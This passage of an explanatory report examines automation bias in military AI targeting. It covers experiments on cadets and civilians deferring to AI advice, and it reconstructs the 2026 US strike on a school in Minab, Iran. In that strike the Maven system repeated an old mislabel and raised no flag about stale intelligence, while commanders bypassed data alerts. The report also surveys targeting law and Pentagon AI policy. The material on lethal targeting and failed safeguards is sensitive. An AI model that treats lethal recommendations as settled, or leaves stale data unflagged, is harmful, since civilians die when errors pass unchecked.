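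In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 of the earlier participants who had attended university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds, where people could verify the answer, the estimated chance of switching to a wrong AI recommendation was about 8 percent for cadets and about 18 percent for civilians. Military training may explain the difference, but the civilians also took the test three years earlier, before chatbots became common, and got 52 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 77 percent for the cadets. The estimates adjust for practice scores, but other differences between the groups may still have affected the results.

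The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust because, judging by the number of trials, it includes cases where people's first answers already matched the advice, so they had nothing to change.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report a test with 81 Australian officer cadets. Each cadet watched 12 short clips of a person approaching or passing friendly troops and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those object-recognition software produces, and the labels could be right or wrong. Neither correct nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions. In one set of clips, cadets made the right decision much less often when the person held a camera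 instead of a rifle, and a correct label did not noticeably improve their choices. The researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, and a group of 81 is too small to rule out a modest effect.

| Participants | Could they check the advice themselves? | Effect of unreliable advice |
|---|---|---|
| Students and public, simulated drone mission | No, the symbol had gone | Changed 58% and 67% of identifications when the robot disagreed |
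| Young civilians, aircraft task | Yes, in the easier rounds | Followed wrong AI advice about 18% of the time |
| West Point cadets, aircraft task | Yes, in the easier rounds | Followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time |
| Australian cadets, video clips | Yes | No significant effect |

The studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but people seem to defer most when they can't check for themselves. Most target reviewers are in that position, since they can see a roof and some trucks but not whether there are missiles inside. The drone experiment may therefore be more relevant to their work than its crude design suggests.

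### The Israeli experiment

The largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, July 2026), tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), by contrast reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", meaning that participants tended to distrust the machine's advice, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

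In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes what appears to be the same research, which he carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. Giving them more detailed information removed the difference. He found no evidence of automation bias, but stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

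The participants approved fewer machine-proposed strikes, which is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to a computer. It is weaker evidence that they catch its mistakes, because the strikes they rejected may not have been the mistaken ones. The participants also had no superior demanding more targets, unlike the officer who described spending about 20 seconds on each name in Gaza.

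If officers trust human analysts more than software, they will probably be less careful with its output when it appears under an analyst's name. That may have happened with the report about the Chinese ship. A label showing which parts of a folder came from software would let reviewers apply the scepticism that the Israeli participants showed.

### Errors that never reach the reviewer

All of these experiments gave people a suggestion to accept or reject. Real software also filters what people see. In one version of this, which an article in War on the Rocks (2026) calls the "triage trap", the software removes the alternatives and shows only its "best" target. Even an alert and sceptical commander then has nothing to compare it with.

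Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt. For example, a reviewer might never open the file containing a furniture workshop's business licence because the software ranked it as irrelevant. This is a large gap in the evidence, since some of the worst targeting mistakes happen because nobody looked at the relevant information.

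Reviewers who judge targets one at a time can also miss the cumulative effect of a campaign. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with a system that finds 50 a day. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often held back partly because they couldn't find or strike everything. If software removes that limit, the total destruction could be far greater even if reviewers correctly approve every target. He presents this as a theoretical argument without data, and leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would do much less damage without the software.

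### What machines can catch

The Vincennes case also supports giving machines a larger part in the review. The ship's computers recorded the correct altitude while frightened crew members reported the wrong one. A simple alarm that compared the reported altitude with the recorded one might have made the captain hesitate. In Kabul, software trained to find people in drone video might have detected the child, though the strike team would have had only two minutes to react.

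In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (2025), Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues randomly split 30 participants into groups with and without an AI tool and gave both groups the same 50 media articles. The group with AI produced better analysis, and its probability estimates were closer to those of experts. CISS, the university centre that ran the experiment, says the advantage appeared under time pressure (*New paper on the use of AI in military intelligence*, 2025). The AI users were no more confident in their sources than the other group, which is mildly reassuring. But the sample was small, and Nitzl and colleagues warn about using AI on ambiguous or contradictory information, the kind that causes many targeting disputes.

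Software is probably most useful in review for dull checks with clear answers. It could search 1,000 folders in minutes and list every one whose newest image is more than a year old, or whose coordinates fall within 100 metres of a registered school. A person in the eleventh hour of a shift will miss some of these. The AI re-checks that the US military reportedly introduced after the Minab school strike are based on similar reasoning.

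If the software is only allowed to pause a target and send it to a person, its false alarms take up time but don't add anyone to the strike list. Reviewers may still become less careful when no warning appears, even if the software had no recent data to check. Displaying "no current image available" would be safer than leaving a blank space that reviewers could take for approval.

Faster tools could also give reviewers more time. If software gathers in minutes the data that used to take an analyst all morning, the analyst could spend the rest of the morning checking. Commanders decide whether to use the time saved for checking or to ask for more targets.

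### Designing the review

One common proposal is for reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or showing the advice only when someone asks for it. They cite a study in which similar measures reduced overtrust when people planned healthy meals.

In their own drone experiments, participants gave an answer first, and most still abandoned it when the robot disagreed. Recording a first judgement may therefore do little to stop people from deferring. Its main benefit is the evidence it leaves. An agency could count how often reviewers change their minds to agree with the machine, ask them for a reason each time and later check who was right.

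Hiding the software's result from reviewers is also harder than it sounds. If they see only buildings that the software nominated, they already know the result for each one. The agency would have to mix in buildings that the software had not nominated and ask the same open question about all of them: what is this place used for?

Planting known errors would test the reviewers directly. Airport security services similarly insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans. A targeting staff might add 20 false folders to a batch of 1,000 and count how many the reviewers reject. If the reviewers catch 12, they are probably catching between 40 and 80 percent of such errors. That range is wide, but it is far more informative than a reviewer's signature. The staff would have to keep the false folders out of the real strike system and remove them before final approval.

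Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate tools than with tools whose accuracy varied. As targeting software improves, its remaining mistakes may become harder to catch because reviewers rarely see one. There seems to be no published trial of planted errors in military targeting. The results would also depend on how realistic the planted errors were, since a misspelled place name is much easier to spot than a target folder that was correct six years ago.

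After the Kabul strike, Said recommended having someone with the strike team whose job is to question its conclusions. A dissenter can change minds. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US cadets who had spent three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets faced a hypothetical choice between losing soldiers and losing civilians. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 changed their answer, in almost equal proportions whether the adviser was a robot or a human. When the adviser then argued for protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again.

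Because that dilemma had no correct answer, the experiment can show that people were influenced but not that they made mistakes. It suggests that people can be swayed by whichever argument they hear last, so a dissenter who objects at the end of every briefing might reverse good decisions as well as bad ones. Tossell and colleagues recommend presenting competing considerations together. In targeting, this would mean giving the dissenter separate access to the raw intelligence and presenting the best innocent explanation alongside the hostile one from the start.

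The dissenter also needs the power to delay a strike. On the Vincennes, someone said that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain acknowledged the remark, but the crew kept treating it as a fighter. A rule that any unresolved doubt delays the strike would be dangerous for a ship that believes it is under attack, but much less so when the target is a warehouse that has stood in the same place for twenty years.

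Reviewers should also be able to refuse without being punished. Under the pressure that Israeli officers described, a reviewer who rejects a doubtful folder takes a personal risk, while one who approves it is unlikely to learn that the approval was a mistake. An "insufficient information" option would help, because both the aircraft and drone experiments forced people to choose between friend and enemy. Commanders could also count a well-founded rejection as completed work.

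No experiment in military targeting appears to have tested this. Reviewers might protect themselves by refusing too many targets, which would leave real launchers free to fire. An agency could check for that by planting sound target folders along with the false ones, then measuring how often reviewers reject the sound ones and approve the false ones. It could then tell whether reviewers were separating good folders from bad or just refusing more of both. A commander who wanted faster approvals could also see how many more errors came with them.

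## The school strike in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war against Iran, at least one US cruise missile hit a primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The attack killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US target records still described the building as part of a naval base, although it had been a school for about ten years. Satellite images, videos and lists of the dead establish the basic facts of the attack. Almost everything known about what happened inside the US military comes from unnamed officials, because the Pentagon has not published its investigation.

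### From naval base to school

The school building was once part of a base of Iran's paramilitary Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images described in NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) show that a wall was built between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the school's separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and identifies a play area in images from 2017. Bloomberg reported that a 2018 image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026).

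The school kept some ties to the Guard, but these did not make it a lawful target. AP reports that it was one of more than 30 schools with the same name that served families close to the Guard or other state institutions. Some pupils were children of officers at the base, and others came from the surrounding area.

The strikes also hit a medical clinic on the same compound. Like the school, it had been walled off from the base, but later, in 2022 according to the Post's reading of the images and around 2024 according to NPR's. If the US database still had one military record for the whole site, instead of one for each function, that would explain both mistakes.

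### The 2019 note

In 2019 an American analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the official store of target data, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. An unnamed US official gave AP a matching account, adding that the analyst had identified the building as a school but that the people developing targets never learned this.

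Several outlets have reported the note, but their reports may not be independent. The Los Angeles Times article appears to be Bloomberg's reporting, since the request for comment it describes came from Bloomberg, so the main support from outside Bloomberg is the official AP cited. It is also unclear whether the analyst sent the formal change request that MIDB requires, or whether someone received one and didn't act on it.

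The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees MIDB, is replacing it with a more automated system called MARS, but the change is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. During operations in Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. MARS might have prevented the Minab error, but only if it had drawn on the tool where the analyst left the note.

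Old imagery is only part of the explanation. The New York Times reported that the military had used seven-year-old images, which would date from about 2019, when the playground markings had been visible for at least a year. If that date is right, reviewers either didn't look closely at the image or trusted the label attached to it.

The choice of which enemy forces to target may also have mattered. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reports that President Trump made Iran's navy a top priority of the war, whereas the Defense Intelligence Agency had long concentrated on Iran's missiles and on other countries. Planners probably relied on records that analysts had less reason to update.

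### Preparing for the first day

Reviewers examined the building several times over the years, but no one updated the database. Central Command reviewed its targets again before the war, but it is unclear whether it asked the intelligence agencies to vet them. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. If the agencies vetted this target, they missed the 2019 note too.

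Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a dying career field. The military had spent two decades on counterterrorism, and as early as 2017 he could barely find people for targeting work.

The staff added hundreds of locations to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the attack, according to Washington Post reporting relayed in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Bloomberg's sources said that an order for an extensive assault came in the final days of February and left far less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts. With Maven, staff built and vetted proposed target lists in minutes instead of hours.

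The most serious allegation about this period is that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date, as Cohen reports for CNN in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, also drawing on CNN's reporting, adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform and included instructions to verify the information again.

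How bad that decision was depends partly on how many targets carried such an alert, a number no public account gives. If 900 of the first 1,000 did, the alert gave commanders little reason to single out Minab but a strong reason to doubt the whole list. If only 30 did, commanders could have checked every one in a day or two.

### The morning of February 28

February 28 was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. According to AP's reconstruction, news arrived at about 9:40 a.m. that bombs were falling on Tehran. The school's staff phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. One father picked up his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two younger relatives, who said their own father was on the way. He and his son set off for the supermarket, and ten minutes later he heard the explosions.

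The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran places the strike between 10:30 and 11:30. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) quotes the mission's findings. The mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring base, and concluded that two weapons had hit the school a short time apart. After the first hit the lower floor, children went upstairs, where the second hit them. AP could not verify how many weapons hit the school.

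The evidence that the United States fired the missile is strong. Bellingcat, a group that analyses public images and data, worked out where a video of a missile diving into the compound was filmed. Weapons specialists identified the missile as a Tomahawk, and the United States was the only country in the war that used Tomahawks.

### The number of dead

Most published death tolls fall between 156 and about 180. The best-documented count comes from Airwars, a civilian-harm monitor that spent months identifying the victims. It named 157 people killed, including 123 children aged 13 or younger and 26 school staff, and put the death toll at no more than 168. It estimated that 95 to 111 people were injured.

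Minab's prosecutor gave a total of 156, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) give higher figures.

| Origin of the figure | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
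| Airwars | 157 to 168 | at least 123 |
| NPR, March 2026 | at least 165 | "many" |
| Iranian state media, as AP reports it | 168 | most of the dead |
| The Week | at least 175 | most of the dead |
| Bloomberg Government, May 2026 | about 180 | not given |
| Iranian state media, as CNN reports it | 182 | 168 |

CNN reported the state media figure as 168 children and 14 adults, which is probably a mistake. AP gives 168 as the total number of people killed, and Airwars could name only 123 children after months of work.

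### What officials said

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to Bloomberg's sources. AP's official said only that the military knew it had struck the area but needed time to confirm that it had hit a school. Cohen's sources said that within a week the first two stages of damage assessment pointed to the United States. Reuters reported on March 5 that an initial internal investigation had found US forces likely responsible (recalled in Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

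President Trump nevertheless suggested the following week that Iran or another country had fired the missile, and called Tomahawks "very generic". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth alleged at a briefing that Iran was using schools to launch attacks. The UN mission found no evidence that anyone had used this school for military purposes.

Admiral Cooper of Central Command came closest to a public admission when he testified on May 19 that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. In June Trump still said, "I don't think it was us." In July he accepted that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces might have led to the strike, but suggested, without offering evidence, that images of American missile fragments could be AI-generated.

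### People, old data or AI

The first detailed explanation blamed human analysts. In March, Albergotti reported, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, that the analysts had missed both changes in satellite images and publicly available information about the school. An internet search could have revealed the error, and Reuters found the school in an Iranian business listing. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake.

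In September Bloomberg cited officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review, who attributed a larger role in the strike to AI. They described three failures that made each other worse: outdated intelligence, cuts to civilian-protection staff and overreliance on AI. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. According to Erfan, some of them had also expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab.

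The Pentagon has not publicly blamed anything for the strike, despite headlines such as IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026). Bloomberg's sources listed AI as one cause among several, and their account fits much of Albergotti's. People had mislabeled the building years before the war, and Maven apparently repeated the error. There is no public evidence that software misidentified the school as a military building in an image, or that Claude selected it.

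Whether confidence in Maven led people to check less remains in dispute. Bloomberg's account makes this plausible, but it is hard to say how much difference it made. The building was probably on a target list already, and a campaign against Iran's navy might have hit it early without any AI. Investigators could learn more from the system's logs, which should show who opened the file on the compound, for how long, and whether they looked at a recent image.

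Bloomberg's account of a warning that never came seems to conflict with CNN's account of warnings that commanders ignored. Both could be right if the alerts appeared in the target-development platform but not in Maven, where staff might have taken the lack of a warning as reassurance. Both could also be right if the alerts covered only the age of the data, while staff expected Maven to flag that a "naval facility" had a playground.

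The UN mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had failed to verify it adequately, according to Reuters' report in The Jerusalem Post, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The US officials cited above don't mention a commander. Such intelligence could have raised the priority of an old target, but there is little public evidence that it did.

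Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Disclaiming responsibility for the data is reasonable in the case of MIDB, which the Defense Intelligence Agency runs. But if some users thought Maven was checking for bad intelligence, and Palantir didn't consider that part of Maven's function, nobody may have been checking. The contract, training materials and screen design would show whether those users had any basis for their belief.

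### Where each safeguard failed

The Minab strike passed through or around at least nine safeguards. The evidence for what happened at each one varies a great deal.

| Safeguard | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Target database | Unable to catch the error, because the 2019 note never reached it | Unnamed officials |
| No-strike list | Probably unable, because it was out of date | A named former Pentagon official, on the list in general |
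| Checking old data against newer images | Skipped or done badly | Inferred from the result |
| Vetting by intelligence agencies | Unknown | None public |
| Legal review | Probably unable, because the file described a military site | Inferred from normal procedure |
| Alerts about old intelligence | Skipped | Unnamed officials, through CNN |
| Review by civilian-harm specialists | Absent for this site | Unnamed officials, through Bloomberg |
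| Maven | Unable, or not set up to flag the problem | Unnamed officials, through Bloomberg |
| Final review 24 to 48 hours before the strike | Unknown whether anyone asked for a comparison of images | Former officials, on normal practice |

Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official who worked on civilian harm, told AP that people at the Pentagon knew the no-strike list was out of date, and that staff cuts had stopped his office's work on updating it.

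Several of these safeguards depended on the same mistaken record. A lawyer who reads that a building is a naval facility has little reason to ask about children, and software that ranks naval facilities will rank it with the others. But the alerts and the comparison with newer images could have prompted a check even if nobody suspected a school. They were probably the best chances to prevent the strike, and neither needed advanced AI. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, which carries the New York Times report, notes that officers are expected to verify older target data with newer imagery or data.

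### Changes to Maven and to procedure

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Palantir said the new functions look for errors "that human review missed". Central Command also added more publicly available information to its targeting process and tightened its rules for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a strike.

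Erfan treats the new functions as an admission that Maven had been missing something important. They suggest that the check was technically possible and that the military could have asked for it sooner, but they don't prove that Palantir was at fault. Companies often add a feature after an accident that they had no duty to prevent.

The new checks would probably have identified the Minab school as a school, because there was years of satellite evidence and at least one public listing. They would be less reliable for the furniture workshop in the earlier example if it had no website and looked like a warehouse from above. There are no published figures on how many errors the checks find or miss.

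Maven also can't correct the military's official databases. If it flags a school, someone still has to get the MIDB record changed, or the old label could return in the next target list. An analyst had found the school in 2019, but the discovery did not lead to a correction.

### The unpublished investigation

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, led by a general from outside Central Command whom it has not named. The general submitted the findings to Central Command in April. Cooper said in May that the inquiry was "coming to an end", and Hegseth said in late June that the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right". According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would not be released until after the November 3 midterm elections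 at the earliest. The report was still unpublished on November 26, according to O'Connor.

By comparison, the Defense Department took less than a month to accept responsibility for the 2021 Kabul drone strike and release details. A US official told CNN that the failures in the Minab case went back years and that Central Command needed to examine them further after April. That could justify a longer investigation, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon has published no interim findings.

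After a notable strike, the Defense Intelligence Agency almost always carries out a third stage of damage assessment, using all the relevant images and intelligence. As of early July nobody had ordered one for Minab, and officials also disagree about why. Cohen's sources said leaders were in "damage control" and wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when the agency's assessment of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted the president. The US official said the independent investigation replaced the third stage, because agencies that might have had a part in the strike should not help assess it.

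That is a fair reason to keep the agency, which runs the target database, from assigning blame. It is a weaker reason for Central Command to restrict the interview findings to a few officers, because US forces were still attacking Iran and other commanders could have used the findings to avoid the same mistake.

### The UN mission's finding

The UN mission published its report on September 17. It drew on satellite images, videos, munitions analysis, Iranian statements and interviews with 73 people, though some of the interviews may have been about Iran's repression of protesters, which the report also covered. The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. That standard of proof is lower than the one required for a criminal conviction, and the report is not legally binding.

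The mission concluded that the school building was the "intended point of impact", so the missile had not gone astray. That doesn't mean the people who chose the target knew it was a school. The mission argued that they were aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly, which it considered worse than negligence. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued more narrowly that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

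Recklessness depends on what the commanders knew, and the mission's evidence is weakest on this point. Shalev reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. CNN's account of bypassed alerts would support the finding if it is accurate, but commanders could have seen a warning that a record was old without knowing that children were inside. Investigators would need to know what the alert for this compound contained, who saw it and what they did next.

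The White House dismissed the Human Rights Council, which appointed the mission, as a source of "unserious nonsense", according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. Neither response, as quoted by AP, addresses the evidence about the school.

### Political pressure

No public evidence shows that anyone pressed analysts to call the school a military site. The label was years old and predated the 2026 demand for targets. The Minab case therefore differs from one in which a demand for confirmation drove the report.

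Pressure for speed is more plausible as a contributing cause. If CNN's sources are right, commanders bypassed the warnings because they were rushing to supply targets for the start of the war. Hegseth had also cut the civilian-protection staff, and he criticised "stupid rules of engagement" soon after the war began. An unnamed former Pentagon official told AP that the strike was a natural result of those cuts and of his emphasis on lethality. But nobody has published an order telling commanders to put speed ahead of checking targets, and commanders often hurry at the start of a war without political interference.

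The evidence of political influence is stronger for the period after the strike. Unnamed sources linked the report's delay to the election, according to Bloomberg, and the missing review to fear of contradicting the president, according to CNN. The US official who spoke to CNN disputes the second claim. The election can't fully explain the delay, because the report was still unpublished three weeks after the vote.

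## Rules, tests and records

The staff procedures that failed at Minab are subject to laws and policies on what a military must check before it attacks and before it adopts new software. Most of their drafters had weapons in mind, so the rules fit decision-support systems less well.

| Rule | What it requires | Whom it binds | Does it cover decision-support systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to verify targets | Everything feasible to confirm that a target is military | Every party to an armed conflict | Yes, because it applies to the attack, whatever tools the staff use |
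| Legal review of new weapons | A check, before adoption, that using the weapon would be lawful | Members of the treaty; the United States does it as policy | Disputed |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Weapon designs that leave room for human judgement, and senior review of some autonomous weapons | The Pentagon, which can waive the reviews | Mostly not |
| Pentagon AI principles (2020) | AI that staff can understand, trace, test and switch off | The Pentagon, as policy | Yes, but without set tests or records |
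| National security AI framework (2024) | Bans on some uses and testing for risky ones | Apparently nobody since June 2026 | It did |
| Pentagon AI strategy (January 2026) | New AI models in use within 30 days of release | The Pentagon | Yes, mainly by speeding up their adoption |

### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires people who plan an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its target is not civilian. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. The duty still binds the United States because it is also customary law, which covers all states. Woodcock and Dorsey also cite the Pentagon's law of war manual on this duty.

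"Feasible" means practicable at the time, given the information and equipment available. Commanders who attack from a distance have to rely on intelligence from others, but a Völkerrechtsblog article notes that they must still judge how reliable it is. The article also cites a report on NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, prepared for the UN war crimes tribunal, which concluded that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets.

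The article argues that commanders must also assess any software that shapes this information. A commander can't test a neural network between two strikes, so they would depend on someone else having tested it beforehand and summarised the results clearly. If nobody has done that, reading the target folder carefully can only partly make up for it.

It is less clear how far a fast campaign excuses a quick check. Woodcock and Dorsey worry that if armies routinely approve targets very quickly, lawyers will come to treat a few minutes of checking as reasonable. That would be a poor standard for strikes on buildings, because the attacker usually chooses the day and so has time to check for longer.

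What counts as reasonable also depends on what a military already knows about its own records. Woodcock and Dorsey describe a Sky documentary in which a former Defense Intelligence Agency target analyst said site records had gone years without review, despite a requirement to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. He alleged that analysts routinely warned their superiors, who considered the situation acceptable. By his account, staff had fully developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran. This is one man's testimony, but if it is accurate, commanders had good reason to distrust any Iranian target record that nobody had checked recently.

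### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of the same treaty requires members to determine, before they adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare, whether international law would prohibit its use. The United States carries out similar reviews under its own policy.

Lawyers disagree about whether a decision-support system is a "means or method of warfare". If it isn't, legal review would cover the missile but not the software that put a building on the target list, even though the software may have more influence on who dies.

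A single review also works poorly for software, because software changes. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, describe the Pentagon's traditional approach as "test now, deploy forever". That works for a tool that does one task and stays the same, but each new version of a language model can bring new faults. A useful review policy would therefore list the changes that require a new review, such as a new model, a new type of source data or a move from desert to city.

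### Directive 3000.09 and the AI principles

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

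Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before forces use them. The Pentagon can waive these reviews for urgent military need. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision of these rules added a flowchart and a working group but imposed no major new limits.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well the reviews work. Months after the revision, officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists a legislative provision that would require the defense secretary to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration.

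The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Maven doesn't fit that definition, because an officer approves each strike. The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, including those that point out and prioritise potential targets for an operator. Maven arguably does this, but the category includes only weapon systems, and the Pentagon bought Maven as a data platform. The directive may therefore cover the missile that hits the furniture workshop but not the software that recommended the workshop as a target.

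CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions. A wider definition would need a limit, since maps and spreadsheets also influence targeting. It could sensibly cover software that nominates, labels or ranks targets and exclude software that only displays what a person has entered.

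In 2020 the Pentagon adopted principles calling for AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" includes having data sources and methods that others can audit. But the principles don't specify which records staff must keep or for how long, so a project office could endorse them in good faith without saving any prompts.

Allied policies use similarly broad wording. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, cites a British standard of "appropriate human oversight" from November 2024 and a NATO principle of "appropriate levels of judgment and care", but neither phrase specifies what a reviewer should check.

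### The 2024 framework and what replaced it

In October 2024 President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 on AI, and the White House published an accompanying framework. Among other things, the framework barred agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning readers, and from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. These rules covered decision-support systems, although a president could cancel the rules at any time.

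The framework was probably still in force when the false report about the Chinese ship went out in the spring of 2026. If the report's conclusion came only from the chatbot, sending it without a warning broke the first rule. A written prohibition evidently does little if the analyst doesn't know about it and no software or supervisor enforces it.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump replaced the memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also rescinds "associated guidance", almost certainly including the framework. The stated reason is that earlier administrations had imposed "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls this a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

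As safeguards, the new memo calls for testing, evaluation and validation of AI systems, and keeps commanders responsible for how their staff use them. It also directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially change a system they depend on without government approval. That clause protects the military from unapproved changes by its vendors, and would also help investigators, who need to know exactly which version of a system was running.

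The memo's section on accountability covers free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and the rights of Americans, but not mistaken strikes on foreign civilians. The memo also defines "AI incident response" as the detection, analysis and repair of failures, but doesn't use the term again in the public text. A classified annex may fill some of these gaps. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the civil-liberties group EPIC, accuses the memo of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

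The memo ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 and a new policy on governing AI in national security systems, both due in early September, and standard testing methods, due a month later. There is no public sign that the Pentagon has issued the directive update. The 2023 version is therefore the latest available to the public, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that it contains no specific testing procedures for AI.

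### The January 2026 strategy

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring unless a statute imposes them. The strategy also requires the department to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release. In the same month, the Pentagon decided that vendors must allow "any lawful use" of their models, so it could no longer rely on a company's own limits as a second safeguard.

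Kane and Chaudhry support much of this. They think many of the old barriers should have been removed already, and argue that the department now needs the staff and facilities to evaluate what it adopts. In May the department raised the number of advanced-AI vendors on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, but did not expand evaluation to match. If each of the eight released one new model every three months, testers would have to finish an evaluation about every eleven days.

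The department also missed its own July deadline for showing early results from its priority AI projects. Outsiders therefore lost a chance to learn how well the tools work, although the missed deadline doesn't show that the tools work badly.

The June memo assigns the methods for testing AI to the defense secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and to the director of national intelligence. Kane and Chaudhry's criticism that it names no office to make sure that AI is reliable is therefore only partly right. The memo doesn't specify who can stop a command from using a model that fails the tests, which is probably the more serious omission.

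### What Congress might require

The board cannot waive a law. The defence act for 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Bills for 2027 would go further.

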